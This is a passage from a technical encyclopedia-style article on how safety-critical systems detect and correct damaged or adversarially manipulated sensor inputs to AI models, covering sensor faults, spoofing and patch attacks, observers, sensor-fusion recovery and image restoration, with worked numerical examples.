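# Automatic correction of damaged or manipulated inputs to AI models in safety-critical systems

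## How inputs go wrong and what a system can do about it

In a growing number of cars, aircraft, robots and medical devices, an AI model turns sensor data into something the machine can act on, such as the distance to an obstacle or the outline of a tumour. Sometimes the data is wrong. Airliners pitched without pilot command in 2005 and 2008 after false sensor data reached the flight computers, and US regulators opened an investigation of Tesla in 2024 over crashes in glare, fog and dust. A system with automatic correction repairs or replaces damaged data before the model uses it. Alternatively, the system can refuse to act on the data, or its designers can train the model to cope with the damage.

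### From camera to brake

One number, the distance from a car to the vehicle ahead, is enough to illustrate most of this subject. In a camera-based driver-assistance system, the camera delivers an image many times a second. A neural network, a model made of layers of simple arithmetic units whose settings are learned from examples, computes the distance from each image. This step, running a trained model on a new input, is called inference. Ordinary control software then uses the distance to control the throttle or brake.

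*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a chain around OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, and adds an emergency brake with simple rules. The brake software divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. It applies 90% braking when that time falls below the car's own speed in metres per second divided by 3.8, 95% when it falls below the speed divided by 5.8, and 100% when it falls below the speed divided by 9.8.

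In one scenario, a car travels at 50 mph (22.4 m/s) behind another at 30 mph, so the gap closes at 8.9 m/s and the time-to-collision thresholds are 5.9, 3.9 and 2.3 seconds. When the cars are 18 m apart, the time to collision is 2.0 seconds and the brake is fully applied. If the network returns 56 m instead of 18 m, the calculated time to collision is 6.3 seconds, which is above every threshold, so the brake stays off.

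Chen and colleagues added 38 m to distances under 20 m, following earlier work on how a printed pattern on the lead car affects a network that estimates distance. With errors of this kind and no safety mechanism, every simulated drive ended in an accident. An emergency brake that used the same falsified distance prevented 19% of the accidents. With the same braking rules but input from its own independent sensor, the brake prevented all of them.

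ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) summarises a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error as a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and a failure as the end of the intended behaviour. For example, a cracked lens is a fault, a reading of 56 m when the true distance is 18 m is an error, and a brake that stays off when it is needed is a failure. A fault does not always lead to an error, nor an error to a failure. Fog and stickers also produce errors, although they are not strictly faults because nothing in the car has broken. Corruption is the wider term for all such damage to an input. Damage to the model's own memory or computation, such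 as a flipped bit in a stored setting, is a different problem with different remedies.

### Three sources of bad readings

Weather is an everyday cause of damaged inputs. Fog reduces the contrast of camera images. It also degrades data from lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. In fog, the echo from a real object fades exponentially with distance, and droplets near the car reflect some of the laser light back to the sensor. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, reproduces both effects. If the echo from the car ahead is still stronger than the light reflected by the fog, the lidar point stays in place but its signal is weaker. Otherwise, a false point closer to the sensor replaces it. In the dataset's densest fog, with visibility at 50 m, the echo from a car 18 m away has about 12% of its clear-air strength. Fog affects radar far less because radar uses radio waves,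 so the dataset leaves its radar data clean. But dirt on a radar's cover weakens the signal, and reflective surroundings can create ghost targets.

Glare and mud usually destroy one patch of an image and leave the rest sharp, so their effect depends heavily on where the patch falls. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) took 688 recorded scenes with a road user in the car's path and covered that road user with an artificial smear of dirt. They then checked the path planned by AutoVLA, a model that plans driving from camera images, against the road user's recorded movements. The share of plans that would have ended in a collision rose from 16.1% to 20.9%. The same smear on the far side of the image gave 16.9%, a change within the noise. This comparison separates the effect of hiding the road user from that of a general loss of image quality. No car drove these plans, so the percentages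 are not crash rates.

Broken sensors corrupt the reading in other patterns. A dropout, where data stops arriving, is the easy case, because software can check for a missing value. *Tureis* (2026), a work on sensors in smart homes, sets such shutdowns apart from faults that leave the sensor sending wrong data, and these are harder to catch:

- A frozen sensor repeats one value. If the distance sticks at 40 m while the gap closes at 8.9 m/s, then two and a half seconds later the true distance is about 18 m.
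- A spike is a jump much faster than the real quantity could change, say from 18 m to 90 and back within a few readings.
- A drift is a slow departure from the truth, for example as heat or vibration shifts the sensor's calibration.

Frozen and late readings are awkward because each was valid a moment earlier. A camera frame that arrives 0.8 seconds late, the longest camera delay in the fault-simulation software that Possenti and colleagues released, makes the car ahead in the example appear 7 m too far away. They call gradual drift particularly insidious because the system keeps operating while its sensors slowly fall out of agreement. Some faults come and go. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures, which a workshop could easily miss.

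Attackers can target the sensors. According to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio-based sensing, researchers have used a cheap copy of a radar chip to shift the distance a car radar measures by up to 10 m in either direction. Others have used false laser signals to make a lidar detect a car that does not exist. In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced how such a fake car could lead to braking. Creating a fake car within 5 m of the target vehicle remains difficult against modern lidars. Faking a moving car further away over many frames is more practical, because the target's own prediction software can extend the fake car's path into a conflict close ahead and trigger hard braking. Corrupted inputs can therefore make a car stop unnecessarily, as well as fail to stop when it should.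 Zhang and colleagues also warn that fooling one component does not guarantee harm, because the false data has to survive every later stage of processing.

Stickers and printed patterns can cause the network to make errors even when the camera is undamaged. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), patterns inserted into real highway video shifted the computed distance by 18.65 m when the lead car was less than 20 m away. That is about half the error in the example above, and small enough that the emergency brake would still come on at 90%, because 18 m would be computed as 37 m and the time to collision as 4.1 seconds. Very small, deliberately computed changes to the pixels can also change a network's decision. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf,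 2018) treats this weakness as related to, but different from, networks' tendency to give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training.

### Why the network answers anyway

A person looking through a muddy windscreen notices the mud, but most neural networks have no output that would indicate a damaged input. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) observes in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that most models in practical use have no way to answer "I don't know".

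A network that sorts images into classes computes a score for each class. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs add up to one and look like probabilities. These outputs depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes whose scores differ by ten, the higher-scoring class gets 99.995%. Unless the designers add a class for ruined images, the ordinary classes always share the full 100%, even when the image is ruined.

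Hein and colleagues proved that a very common type of network approaches 100% confidence in one class as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. The network's scores are made up of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces extend forever. On an outermost piece, each class's score changes at a constant rate, and because the rates differ between classes, the gap between scores grows without limit. The theorem does not strictly cover a foggy photograph, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values cannot, but it explains why networks are often very confident about unfamiliar inputs. For example, a network in *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) read a rotated handwritten 8 as a 6 with 99.95% confidence. Confidence can be close to its maximum even on clean images. For the networks in *ADS-C* (2026), the median confidence on a standard set of small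 photographs was above 99.999%.

A network that computes a distance outputs a number rather than a class. Unless its designers gave it a second output for its own uncertainty, an estimate of 56 m based on a ruined image looks the same as one based on a good image. Valdenegro-Toro shows a model with such an output, trained on one stretch of a wave-shaped curve. Outside that stretch its predictions are wrong, but its stated margin of error also widens, which other software could use as a warning.

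Guo and Song collected plans from driving models that had no warning their input was damaged. Among the scenes where AutoVLA's plan collided only after dirt covered the road user, 92% of the plans covered more distance than the plan for the clean image, by 5.4 m on average. Impromptu-VLA also kept or raised its speed. Qwen-Drive slowed down under local dirt and glare but mostly did not in fog, where its collision rate rose by 8.7 percentage points. These models are therefore not always overconfident, but one that is cautious under one kind of corruption may not be cautious under another.

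### The same reading, handled three ways

In the earlier example, the network gave a distance of 56 m when the true distance was 18 m. If the car also has a radar, which gives 18.5 m, it has redundancy, meaning more measurements than it needs to determine the distance. The residual is the difference between a reading and the value that other evidence predicts for it. In this case it is 37.5 m. A gate is a test that decides whether a correction is applied or its result passed on. The simplest kind compares the residual with a limit, such as 5 m.

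Correction changes or replaces the input so that it is closer to what a healthy sensor would have delivered. Here the system would replace the 56 m reading with 18.5 m, the time to collision would drop to 2.1 seconds, and the car would brake fully. The evidence for a correction can also come from the same sensor. Guo and Song repaired camera images using the last clean frame from the same camera, filling in small damaged areas and replacing the whole frame when more than a quarter of it was lost. When dirt hid the road user, this cut AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0% to 16.0%. The method needs a recent clean frame, which is not available in persistent fog.

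Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, applied the idea one stage later, to the values that a network had already computed. In 54 simulated cruise-control scenarios, the car was always safe with true readings but crashed or left its lane in 45 with the network's readings. All 45 were in fog and rain that the researchers had picked for being hard. Their correction uses a second network to estimate the range of true situations that could have produced a reading, and gives the controller the most dangerous one. This made 33 of the 45 scenarios safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the estimated range did not always contain the true situation.

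Rejection means refusing to act on an input that the system judges unreliable and falling back on something else, such as slowing down or handing control to a person. Its advantage is that the system does not need to find the true distance, only to detect that the 56 m reading is unreliable. But the fallback has to work in the time left. Chen and colleagues assume that a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. In that time the gap closes by 22 m, more than the 18 m available. In their simulations, drivers acting alone prevented 40% of the accidents caused by false distances. To avoid a collision here, the car would have to brake by itself or reject the reading much earlier.

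Tolerance is a model's ability to give the right output from an uncorrected, corrupted input. A network trained on enough foggy, dirty and stickered images might compute something near 18 m from the same image that misled the original network. This approach needs no second sensor or gate, but it also leaves nothing to catch the network's errors. If the training did not cover that kind of corruption, the wrong estimate of 56 m goes straight to the brake software.

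Correction and rejection both depend on detection, which can fail by treating a healthy reading as corrupted (a false alarm) or by accepting a corrupted one (a missed detection). Raising the detection limit reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. A limit of 5 m catches the error of 38 m at once, but a drift of half a metre per minute stays under it for ten minutes. A limit of half a metre would catch the drift sooner but would also react to ordinary measurement noise. False alarms can do harm even when the response is mild. Guo and Song tried a cruder repair that swapped in the old frame whenever their detector flagged anything. The detector flagged some area in most clean images, so the repair kept replacing good frames with stale ones, and the collision rate on clean input rose slightly, from 16.3% to 17.0%.

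### Where the three responses part

Four questions divide the people who would correct the reading from those who would reject it or leave it to a better-trained model.

1. How much redundancy does correction need? The radar disagreed with the camera, but two readings alone do not show which of them is wrong, and a single cause can spoil both.
2. Does correction withstand an attacker who knows about it? Such an attacker could keep the false distance just inside the gate, or go after the radar as well.
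3. Does correction hide real faults? A car that brakes properly on substituted data may drive for months with a cracked lens.
4. Is stopping safer than continuing on corrected data? A stationary car in a fast lane is a hazard too, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all.

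## The case for correction from other sensors and physical models

In the example of the car 18 m behind another, radar showed that the camera's reading of 56 m was false. Even without radar, the car had good evidence against that reading. A tenth of a second earlier, the gap was 18.9 m and closing at 8.9 m/s. For the gap to grow to 56 m in that time, the car ahead would have had to pull away at about 370 m/s, which is faster than sound.

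The case for correction rests on the overlap between sensor measurements. The laws of motion relate position, speed and acceleration, air pressure falls with height, and a wheel that turns at a known rate covers a known distance. A machine with half a dozen sensors therefore measures the same few quantities several times over, and it can often replace a bad reading with a value computed from the others. On this view, stopping the machine leaves the remaining information unused, and so does training a network to guess the distance from a ruined image when the sensor next to it provides better evidence.

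### Voting

When three sensors measure the same quantity, software can take the middle reading. If they give 18.2, 18.5 and 56 m, the middle reading is 18.5 m, while the average would be 30.9 m. The method needs no model and no limit to tune, and it works as long as most sensors are healthy.

Voting among copies of a sensor requires extra hardware. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024) list the sensors on the small drones and rovers they tested in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*. One typical drone has three gyroscopes (which measure rotation), three accelerometers and three magnetometers, but only one GPS receiver and one barometer, so nothing on board can outvote a false GPS position. Copies of a sensor also sit close together, so a loud sound that disturbs one gyroscope will probably disturb the other two. Dash and colleagues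 therefore assumed that an attack on one type of sensor affects every copy of it.

### Predicting the reading

Analytical redundancy replaces the extra sensor with a calculation. The software keeps an estimate of the machine's state, meaning the numbers that describe its motion, such as position and speed. At every time step it does three things:

1. It predicts the new state from the old one and the latest command: predicted state = f(old state, command). Here f is a model of how the machine moves.
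2. It works out what the sensor ought to read in that state and takes the residual: residual = reading − predicted reading.
3. It moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading: new state = predicted state + K × residual.

Engineers call such an algorithm an observer. The Kalman filter is an observer that calculates the gain K from the uncertainty of the prediction and of the sensor. For a single quantity, K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance (the squared typical error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor. If the typical error is 0.5 m for the prediction and 1 m for the sensor, K = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2.

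In the running example, the prediction is 18.9 − 0.9 = 18.0 m. A healthy but noisy reading of 18.6 m moves the estimate to 18.1 m. A false reading of 56 m moves it to 25.6 m, and after five readings with the same error the estimate is 26 m too long. A plain Kalman filter therefore smooths ordinary noise well but follows a persistent false reading within half a second. A gate fixes this: when the residual exceeds a limit, the software sets K to zero for that reading and uses the prediction instead. The residual can also serve as a fault report if it is recorded.

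### A distance correction for a small car

Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, built a recent version of this idea on the Quanser QCar 2, a small indoor test car. It carries a lidar and a depth camera, which gives a distance for each part of the image. Their Object Distance Correction Algorithm (ODCA) repairs the camera's distance to an obstacle one reading at a time:

1. Chronos, a large pretrained model that forecasts series of numbers, receives the recent distances and produces a set of possible continuations. ODCA keeps their mean and their spread.
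2. A very small network, with 921 trainable settings, takes the current reading, the camera's confidence in it and the forecast, and computes an amount to add. The repaired distance is the reading plus this amount.
3. A straight-line formula converts the lidar's range into the distance that the camera should show.
4. The gate computes a weight w from the disagreement between camera and lidar: w = ((disagreement − low limit) / (high limit − low limit))^γ. Before applying the exponent γ, it cuts the fraction off at 0 and 1.
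5. The output is a blend: (1 − w) × camera reading + w × repaired distance.

The paper gives no values for the limits, so this example uses 0.2 m and 1.0 m, with γ = 1. If the camera reads 1.5 m and the converted lidar range is 0.9 m, the disagreement is 0.6 m and w = (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. If the small network adds −0.6 m, the repaired distance is 0.9 m and the output is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.2 m, so half of the error remains. A disagreement under 0.2 m would leave the reading unchanged, and one over 1.0 m would replace it completely.

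The blend therefore handles medium errors worst. With these limits and a perfect repair, the most harmful camera error is 0.5 m, of which 0.31 m reaches the brakes, while an error of 1 m does no harm.

In ODCA, the lidar triggers the correction but doesn't supply the corrected distance. Tsai and colleagues tried to compute the camera's distance directly from the lidar and got unstable results, which they attributed to the sensors' different geometry and to noise in locating the object. ODCA instead derives the replacement distance mainly from the camera's recent data. Physics plays a smaller part than the general argument suggests. During training, a penalty discourages corrected distances that change at a different rate than the car's speed implies, but the algorithm has no model of motion when it runs. Adding that penalty to the other training goals lowered the error only from 0.366 to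 0.362 m.

For the main test, the researchers recorded 67,821 samples in 13 sequences at 1 to 2 m/s. At 50 samples a second, that is about 23 minutes of driving. They then added offsets, low confidence values and blackouts to the camera data at three strengths, and kept a fifth of the data for testing. The table gives the errors in metres as root mean squares, a kind of average that counts large errors more heavily.

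| Corruption | ODCA | Chronos forecast alone | Best of four other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.111 | 0.229 | 0.144 |
| Medium | 0.193 | 0.363 | 0.300 |
| Strong | 0.323 | 0.503 | 0.498 |

Compared with the Chronos forecast alone, ODCA cut the error by 52%, 47% and 36%. Under strong corruption, it also had a lower error than the lidar alone (0.600 m) and a Kalman-type filter (0.450 m). But these errors are measured against the camera's own clean signal, so the test would not reveal a camera that was badly calibrated from the start. The paper's error tables also omit the uncorrected reading, so they don't show how much ODCA improves on it.

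In the braking trials, a car drove towards a stop sign while a patch covered at least 90% of the sign for 0.5 to 3 seconds. The car stopped properly in 30 of 30 cases without the patch, 5 of 30 with it, and 24 of 30 with the patch and ODCA. In the successful stops, braking took an average of 0.16 seconds without the patch, 2.65 seconds with it, and 0.19 seconds with the patch and ODCA. The difference between 5 and 24 is far too large to be chance, but the number of stops per setting is unclear, because the paper describes ten runs with two stops each, which makes 20 rather than 30.

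The patch made the detector lose the sign, so the distance was missing rather than wrong, and the trials mostly tested how well ODCA fills in missing distances. The remaining failures came mainly from patches that lasted the full 3 seconds, much longer than the 0.32 seconds that ODCA forecasts ahead.

### When the lidar is wrong or missing

ODCA treats every disagreement between the camera and lidar as a camera error. The gate uses only the size of the difference, so a false lidar point opens it as wide as a false camera reading does. The harm may be modest, because training pushes the added amount towards zero when the camera data looks normal. However, Tsai and colleagues corrupted only the camera side, so their results don't show how ODCA performs with a faulty lidar.

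Lidar noise also makes the limits hard to set. If the lidar alone is typically 0.6 m away from the clean camera signal, a low limit of 0.2 m would often open the gate on healthy input, and a limit above 0.6 m would miss camera errors of that size. The problem may be smaller in practice, because Tsai and colleagues report that the disagreement separated attacked from clean readings well. A few very bad lidar readings could therefore account for much of the 0.6 m.

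When the lidar returns no data, ODCA sets w to 1 and passes on the repaired distance in full, so the correction runs at full strength when no second sensor can check it. This choice has some merit, because setting w to 0 would let every false camera reading through, and a well-trained correction hardly alters a clean one. But thick fog or a power fault can disable the lidar and damage the camera image at the same time. In lasting fog, the recent distances that Chronos needs for its forecast are bad as well. It seems safer to allow the ungated correction for a fraction of a second and then reject the input.

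### Finding the false sensor on a drone

ODCA corrects a sensor that its designers chose in advance. A drone with five types of sensor needs software that can determine in flight which one to correct. Several older recovery methods avoided this problem by ignoring every sensor after an alarm and steering by a model alone. Dash and colleagues tested one of these methods on a real drone, falsifying its GPS and accelerometer data during a planned climb to 10 m. Without sensor feedback, the drone overshot to 18 m and later landed 15 m from its target.

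Their own system, DeLorean, which they first described in 2022, distrusts only the sensors that it finds to be false. It works as follows:

- **Saving.** While there is no alarm, DeLorean records the vehicle's state in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds. The slowest attacks in their trials took 15 to 18 seconds to detect, hence the length. After an alarm DeLorean discards the current window and keeps the one before it.
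- **Diagnosis.** For every quantity, such as position or angle, it measures the change from one time step to the next. It compares this with a limit learned from flights without attacks (the median change plus three standard deviations). For one drone's position along one axis the limit is 3.4 m. If two comparisons in a row exceed the limit, DeLorean treats the sensor behind that quantity as compromised.
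- **Reconstruction.** For the compromised sensors, it starts from the last saved state and runs the equations of motion forward to the present. For all the others it uses the current readings. A recovery controller then steers by the combined state.

The next table shows the share of simulated missions that ended within 10 m of the destination, for DeLorean and for the method that treats every sensor as untrustworthy.

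| Sensor types attacked | DeLorean | Distrust all sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 100% | 84% |
| 3 | 100% | 84% |
| 4 | 88% | 82% |
| 5 (all) | 82% | 82% |

This is good evidence for the argument from overlap, because DeLorean's advantage comes from the healthy sensors and disappears when none are left. The healthy sensors also save time. With one type under attack, recovery lengthened the mission by 2.4%, compared with 14.5% for the other method. On three real drones and a rover, DeLorean completed 92.5% of missions on average, without a crash. Diagnosis also matters, and DeLorean identified the right sensors in 95% of cases with one to four types under attack, while simpler methods that compare each residual with a limit did so in 56 to 63%.

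These tests were lenient in some respects. Dash and colleagues added the false values in software, assumed there were no obstacles, and accepted a miss of up to 10 m. The tests in *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) also used software attacks, but they took place in simulated suburbs and cities with obstacles and required the vehicle to finish within 5 m. In these tests, DeLorean recovered only about 46% of missions, even though the attacks hit just one sensor at a time, and 81% of its failures ended in a collision.

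SpecGuard itself recovered 92.1% of missions in the same tests, and none of its failures ended in a collision. It reuses DeLorean's state reconstruction unchanged and pairs it with a new controller, a network trained by trial and error in simulation to follow rules such as keeping a minimum height and a safe distance from obstacles. The training reward depended on the margin by which the vehicle kept each rule, and a second program learned to attack the controller at the worst moments. In 20 missions on each of two real vehicles, SpecGuard recovered 90% and 100%.

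Since both systems reconstruct the state in the same way, the doubling of the success rate must come from how the controller used the corrected data. An estimate that is a few metres off is harmless in open sky, but beside a building it can cause a crash unless the controller leaves room for the error. Dash and colleagues also found that the reconstruction had a third of the error of ordinary sensor fusion or of a network trained to remove noise.

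In later work, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones*, used a physical model to compute a drone's height after an attack on its GPS. Continuing to use the healthy sensors brought the drone slightly closer to the middle of its target range than distrusting all of them, which agrees with the DeLorean results. The group behind DeLorean has partly moved away from explicit correction, and its newer method is closer to tolerating attacks than to correcting the inputs. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn the last 200 time steps of sensor data into a summary that attacks hardly disturb, and a controller to fly by that summary. In simulation, it completed 88% of missions with no crashes in the main tests.

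*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) improves the diagnosis. The software estimates the probability that each sensor is under attack and updates it with every alarm. When the probability is neither high nor low, the software gives the machine a small extra command as a test. It picks the command for which the predictions with and without the suspect sensor differ most, and the next reading shows which prediction was right. After disabling a sensor, the software recomputes its recent estimates from stored data, leaving out that sensor's readings. The method did better than two other kinds of recovery at balancing a pole on a moving cart, particularly in long attacks.

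The test command helps only if its effect depends on the state being checked. A drone's thrust pushes it in a different direction when it is tilted, so a burst of thrust can reveal a false tilt reading. Braking slows a car equally whether the gap ahead is 18 m or 56 m, so a test of the brakes would not show which distance is correct in the running example.

### How long a substitute lasts

A substitute that comes from a model gets worse with time. Suppose that a drone loses GPS and computes its position from its accelerometer, which reads 0.05 m/s² too high. This is about half a percent of gravity, and an error of 0.3 degrees in the drone's estimated tilt would have the same effect. The speed error grows as 0.05 × t, and the position error as ½ × 0.05 × t²:

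- After 10 seconds, the position is wrong by 2.5 m.
- After 20 seconds, it is wrong by 10 m.
- After 60 seconds, it is wrong by 90 m.

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes the same build-up of error in small drones that have lost satellite navigation and rely on inertial sensors alone. The same calculation applies to a motion model whose acceleration is slightly off, for instance because of wind. DeLorean may have to run its model forward for 15 seconds or more, and in 15 seconds an acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² becomes a position error of 5.6 m. That is within the 10 m limit used to define success for DeLorean but exceeds the 5 m limit used for SpecGuard.

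How long a substitute value stays accurate depends on what the machine can still measure. If a car travelling at 22.4 m/s loses GPS but still has a wheel sensor with an error of 1%, its estimated position would be off by 2.2 m after 10 seconds and 13 m after a minute, because the error grows in proportion to time rather than to its square. The gap to another car is much harder to predict, since the other driver can brake. If the lead car starts braking at 6 m/s² just after the last good reading, a forecast that assumes constant speed overestimates the gap by 3 m after one second and 12 m after two.

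*TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, since it rebuilt the gap to the car ahead throughout simulated 30-second attacks with a mean error of only 0.2 to 0.4 m. The software starts the recovery when the readings imply driving behavior outside the range seen in normal traffic. Recovery started within a tenth of a second for five kinds of attack, but took 8.7 seconds on average to start for one that froze the car's own speed reading. However, the calculation takes the true speed of the lead car as given and adds up the difference between the two cars' speeds over time. A real car would have to measure the lead car's speed, perhaps with the sensor under attack. If that measurement were off by 0.5 m/s throughout, the rebuilt gap would be wrong by 15 m after 30 seconds.

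A substitute based on fresh measurements does not expire in this way. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) reports simulated flights in which false satellite signals slowly shifted the GPS positions of drones that measured their distances to one another. A few drones had a trusted position reference of their own, and the rest worked out their positions from the distances. The error stayed at 0.45 m for the drones with a reference and 0.56 m for those without, however fast the false positions drifted.

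## The case for restoring images with trained models, and the risk of invented detail

A system can replace a bad reading with a value from another sensor when both measure the same thing, such as a distance. But only a car's camera can show the colour of a traffic light, the text on a sign, or whether the shape at the kerb is a child or a litter bin. When mud or fog spoils the image, most of the remaining evidence is in the image itself and in what a trained model has learned about how roads usually look, and restoration combines the two.

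A restorer sits between the camera and the perception model. It takes a damaged image and passes on a cleaner one in the same format, so the perception model needs no changes. *PERSTAT* (2026), a work on noise in vehicle cameras, gives two reasons to avoid such changes: designers can retrain a model only for damage they know about in advance, and rechecking a changed model is expensive. One restorer can also serve many models. A car may run separate networks for lanes, signs and pedestrians on the same camera, and without a restorer each would need its own training on foggy and dirty images. Restoration also needs no second sensor, so it suits cheap cars and small drones.

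There is some direct evidence that restoring images helps unchanged models. *Traffic Image Restoration under Adverse Weather via Frequency-Aware Mamba* (2025) used one restorer to process images for two existing models, Detectron2, which finds objects, and Segment Anything, which outlines them. It reports clearly better outlines on restored images than on damaged ones. One of the detection tests used only 50 images.

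However, a better-looking image does not guarantee better decisions. The tests in *PERSTAT* therefore compare a driving model's decisions on restored frames with its decisions on the clean frames. Each model that receives restored images needs its own test, so restoration saves less checking than it first appears to.

### Noise, haze and holes

Noise is the easiest kind of damage to repair, because the neighbours of a bad pixel still contain information about it. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it. If a white speck of 255 sits among eight road pixels with values between 118 and 122, the filter replaces it with the middle of the nine values, 120. A trained denoiser removes noise more precisely. Its developers add noise to clean images and train it to reproduce the originals as closely as possible, usually by minimising the average squared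 difference. The same method works for rain, fog and blur.

Inpainting fills regions where the camera recorded nothing of the scene. Older methods, such as Telea's, spread the surrounding colours inwards. LaMa is a network trained to complete images with large holes. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a plausible picture, so it can fill the same hole differently each time it runs.

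Dirt on glass close to the camera calls for both deblurring and inpainting. *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (2025) treats partial occlusion, where some light from the scene still gets past the dirt, as a deblurring problem, and complete occlusion, where none does, as an inpainting problem. The difference matters a great deal for safety because a deblurred region is an estimate based on light from the scene, while an inpainted region is a guess based on its surroundings.

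An older approach discards the damaged image altogether and uses a similar one from the training data. *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind called InputReflector. One network measures how far a new input is from the training data and sorts it into one of three groups. Normal inputs go straight to the classifier, and inputs that are too far away raise an alarm. For those in between, such as a blurred photograph of a dress, a second network finds the nearest training image, and the system uses that image's label as its answer.

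InputReflector recognised 77% of the deviating inputs and corrected 77.5% of them. On a mixture of normal and deviating images, accuracy rose from 50% to 84.6%. The starting accuracy was low largely because Xiao and colleagues blurred, brightened or zoomed each test image until the original classifier got it wrong. Training the classifier on blurred images as well gave 84.0%, so correcting inputs was only slightly more accurate than training the model to tolerate them, and InputReflector's main advantage was its alarm for inputs it could not correct.

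All of these results come from small images with ten possible labels. Road scenes don't fit a short list of labels, and the training image closest to a given scene shows a different road with different people on it.

### Choosing among restorers

Real weather usually damages an image in more than one way. A photograph taken on a rainy night may be dark, noisy and blurred, with streaks of rain in the air and drops on the lens. Specialised restorers exist for each kind of damage, but their order matters because repairing one kind can make the next harder to repair.

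Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *JarvisIR*, gave the choice to a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. The model assesses the damage, picks the restorers and their order, and calls them one after another. The researchers trained it in two stages:

1. They damaged clean images artificially, searched exhaustively for the best sequence of restorers, and taught the model to reproduce it. The dataset, CleanBench, has 150,000 such examples.
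2. They continued with most of 80,000 real examples of rain, night, snow and fog. No clean versions of these exist, so networks that rate image quality scored the restored images, and the model learned to prefer the sequences with the higher scores.

On 2,000 held-out real images, the model's choices ranked on average within the best 4.8% of all possible sequences, compared with 18.6% for a human expert who planned a sequence for each image individually and 43.2% for random choices. The model improved the average quality score by 50% over earlier restorers that handle every kind of damage in a single network.

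The benchmark behind that figure does not test driving or object detection. Its four scores, MUSIQ, MANIQA, CLIP-IQA+ and LIQE, estimate how good an image looks, and the first two also served as rewards during training. On the rain images, the MANIQA score was 75% higher than the best competitor's, while the two scores not used in training were 17% and 34% higher. The restored images therefore do look better, but the headline figure probably overstates the improvement. *TIR-Agent* (2026), a later system of the same type, changes the weights of its quality scores during training to keep the model from exploiting any one of them. *PrismRestore* (2026) describes several other successors, some of which search through many possible plans or reuse plans from earlier images. However, no sequence of restorers can recover what is missing from a hole in an image, because that light never reached the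 sensor.

### One pedestrian in a thousand frames

Suppose mud covers the part of an image that would show the road ahead. In one frame out of 1,000, the mud hides a pedestrian, and in the other 999 it hides empty road. The area around the mud looks the same in both cases.

A network trained to minimise the average squared error learns to output the average of the possible contents. If the road has a brightness of 120 and the pedestrian's coat 60, the best output for a pixel is 0.999 × 120 + 0.001 × 60 = 119.94, which rounds to 120, the brightness of plain road. A generative model that samples from the possibilities does no better. Even if perfectly calibrated, it would paint a pedestrian at random in one filling out of 1,000, so it would miss 999 of every 1,000 real pedestrians.

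The restorer's average performance is excellent because empty road is the right answer 99.9% of the time. The usual measure of image fidelity, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), hardly reflects the failure either. It is 10 × log₁₀(255² / average squared error), in decibels, and higher is better. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a distant pedestrian might cover 1,000 pixels. If erasing the pedestrian makes each of those pixels wrong by 60 and the rest of the frame is perfect, the PSNR is still almost 46 dB. For comparison, in one example from *PERSTAT*, restorers removed the noise but also erased an arm, and their results scored about 30 dB.

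Restoration also hides which parts of the scene the camera could not see. Suppose the chance that a pedestrian is in a given patch of the image is 1 in 1,000, and the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in plain view. If the camera can see the patch and the detector finds nobody, the chance that someone is there falls to about 1 in 100,000. If a model filled in the patch with empty road, the detector will find nobody whether or not someone is there, so the chance is still 1 in 1,000. A planner that treats the filled-in patch as seen therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of about 100. Without restoration, the black patch would at least have given other software a reason to slow the car down.

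Inpainting software does erase people and objects from images of roads. In *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) used this effect to find obstacles. They cut squares of road out of an image and had a general-purpose inpainter, which they had not trained on roads, fill them in from the surroundings. The inpainter mostly replaced obstacles with plausible road surface. A second network then compared the original and inpainted images, and identified obstacles by the significant differences between them.

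The method needs the original image for comparison, which is not available for an area covered by mud. Lis and colleagues also noticed that the inpainter could re-create an obstacle if part of it stuck out of the erased square. The danger is therefore greatest when dirt covers the whole pedestrian, which is more likely for someone small or far away.

### Vandalised cameras

The most useful test of restoration for driving comes from Choudhry and Das (2026), in *REVIVE*, because it counts the objects that a detector finds and does not stop at image quality. The work deals with spray paint, stickers and mud on a car's camera. Its pipeline has five steps:

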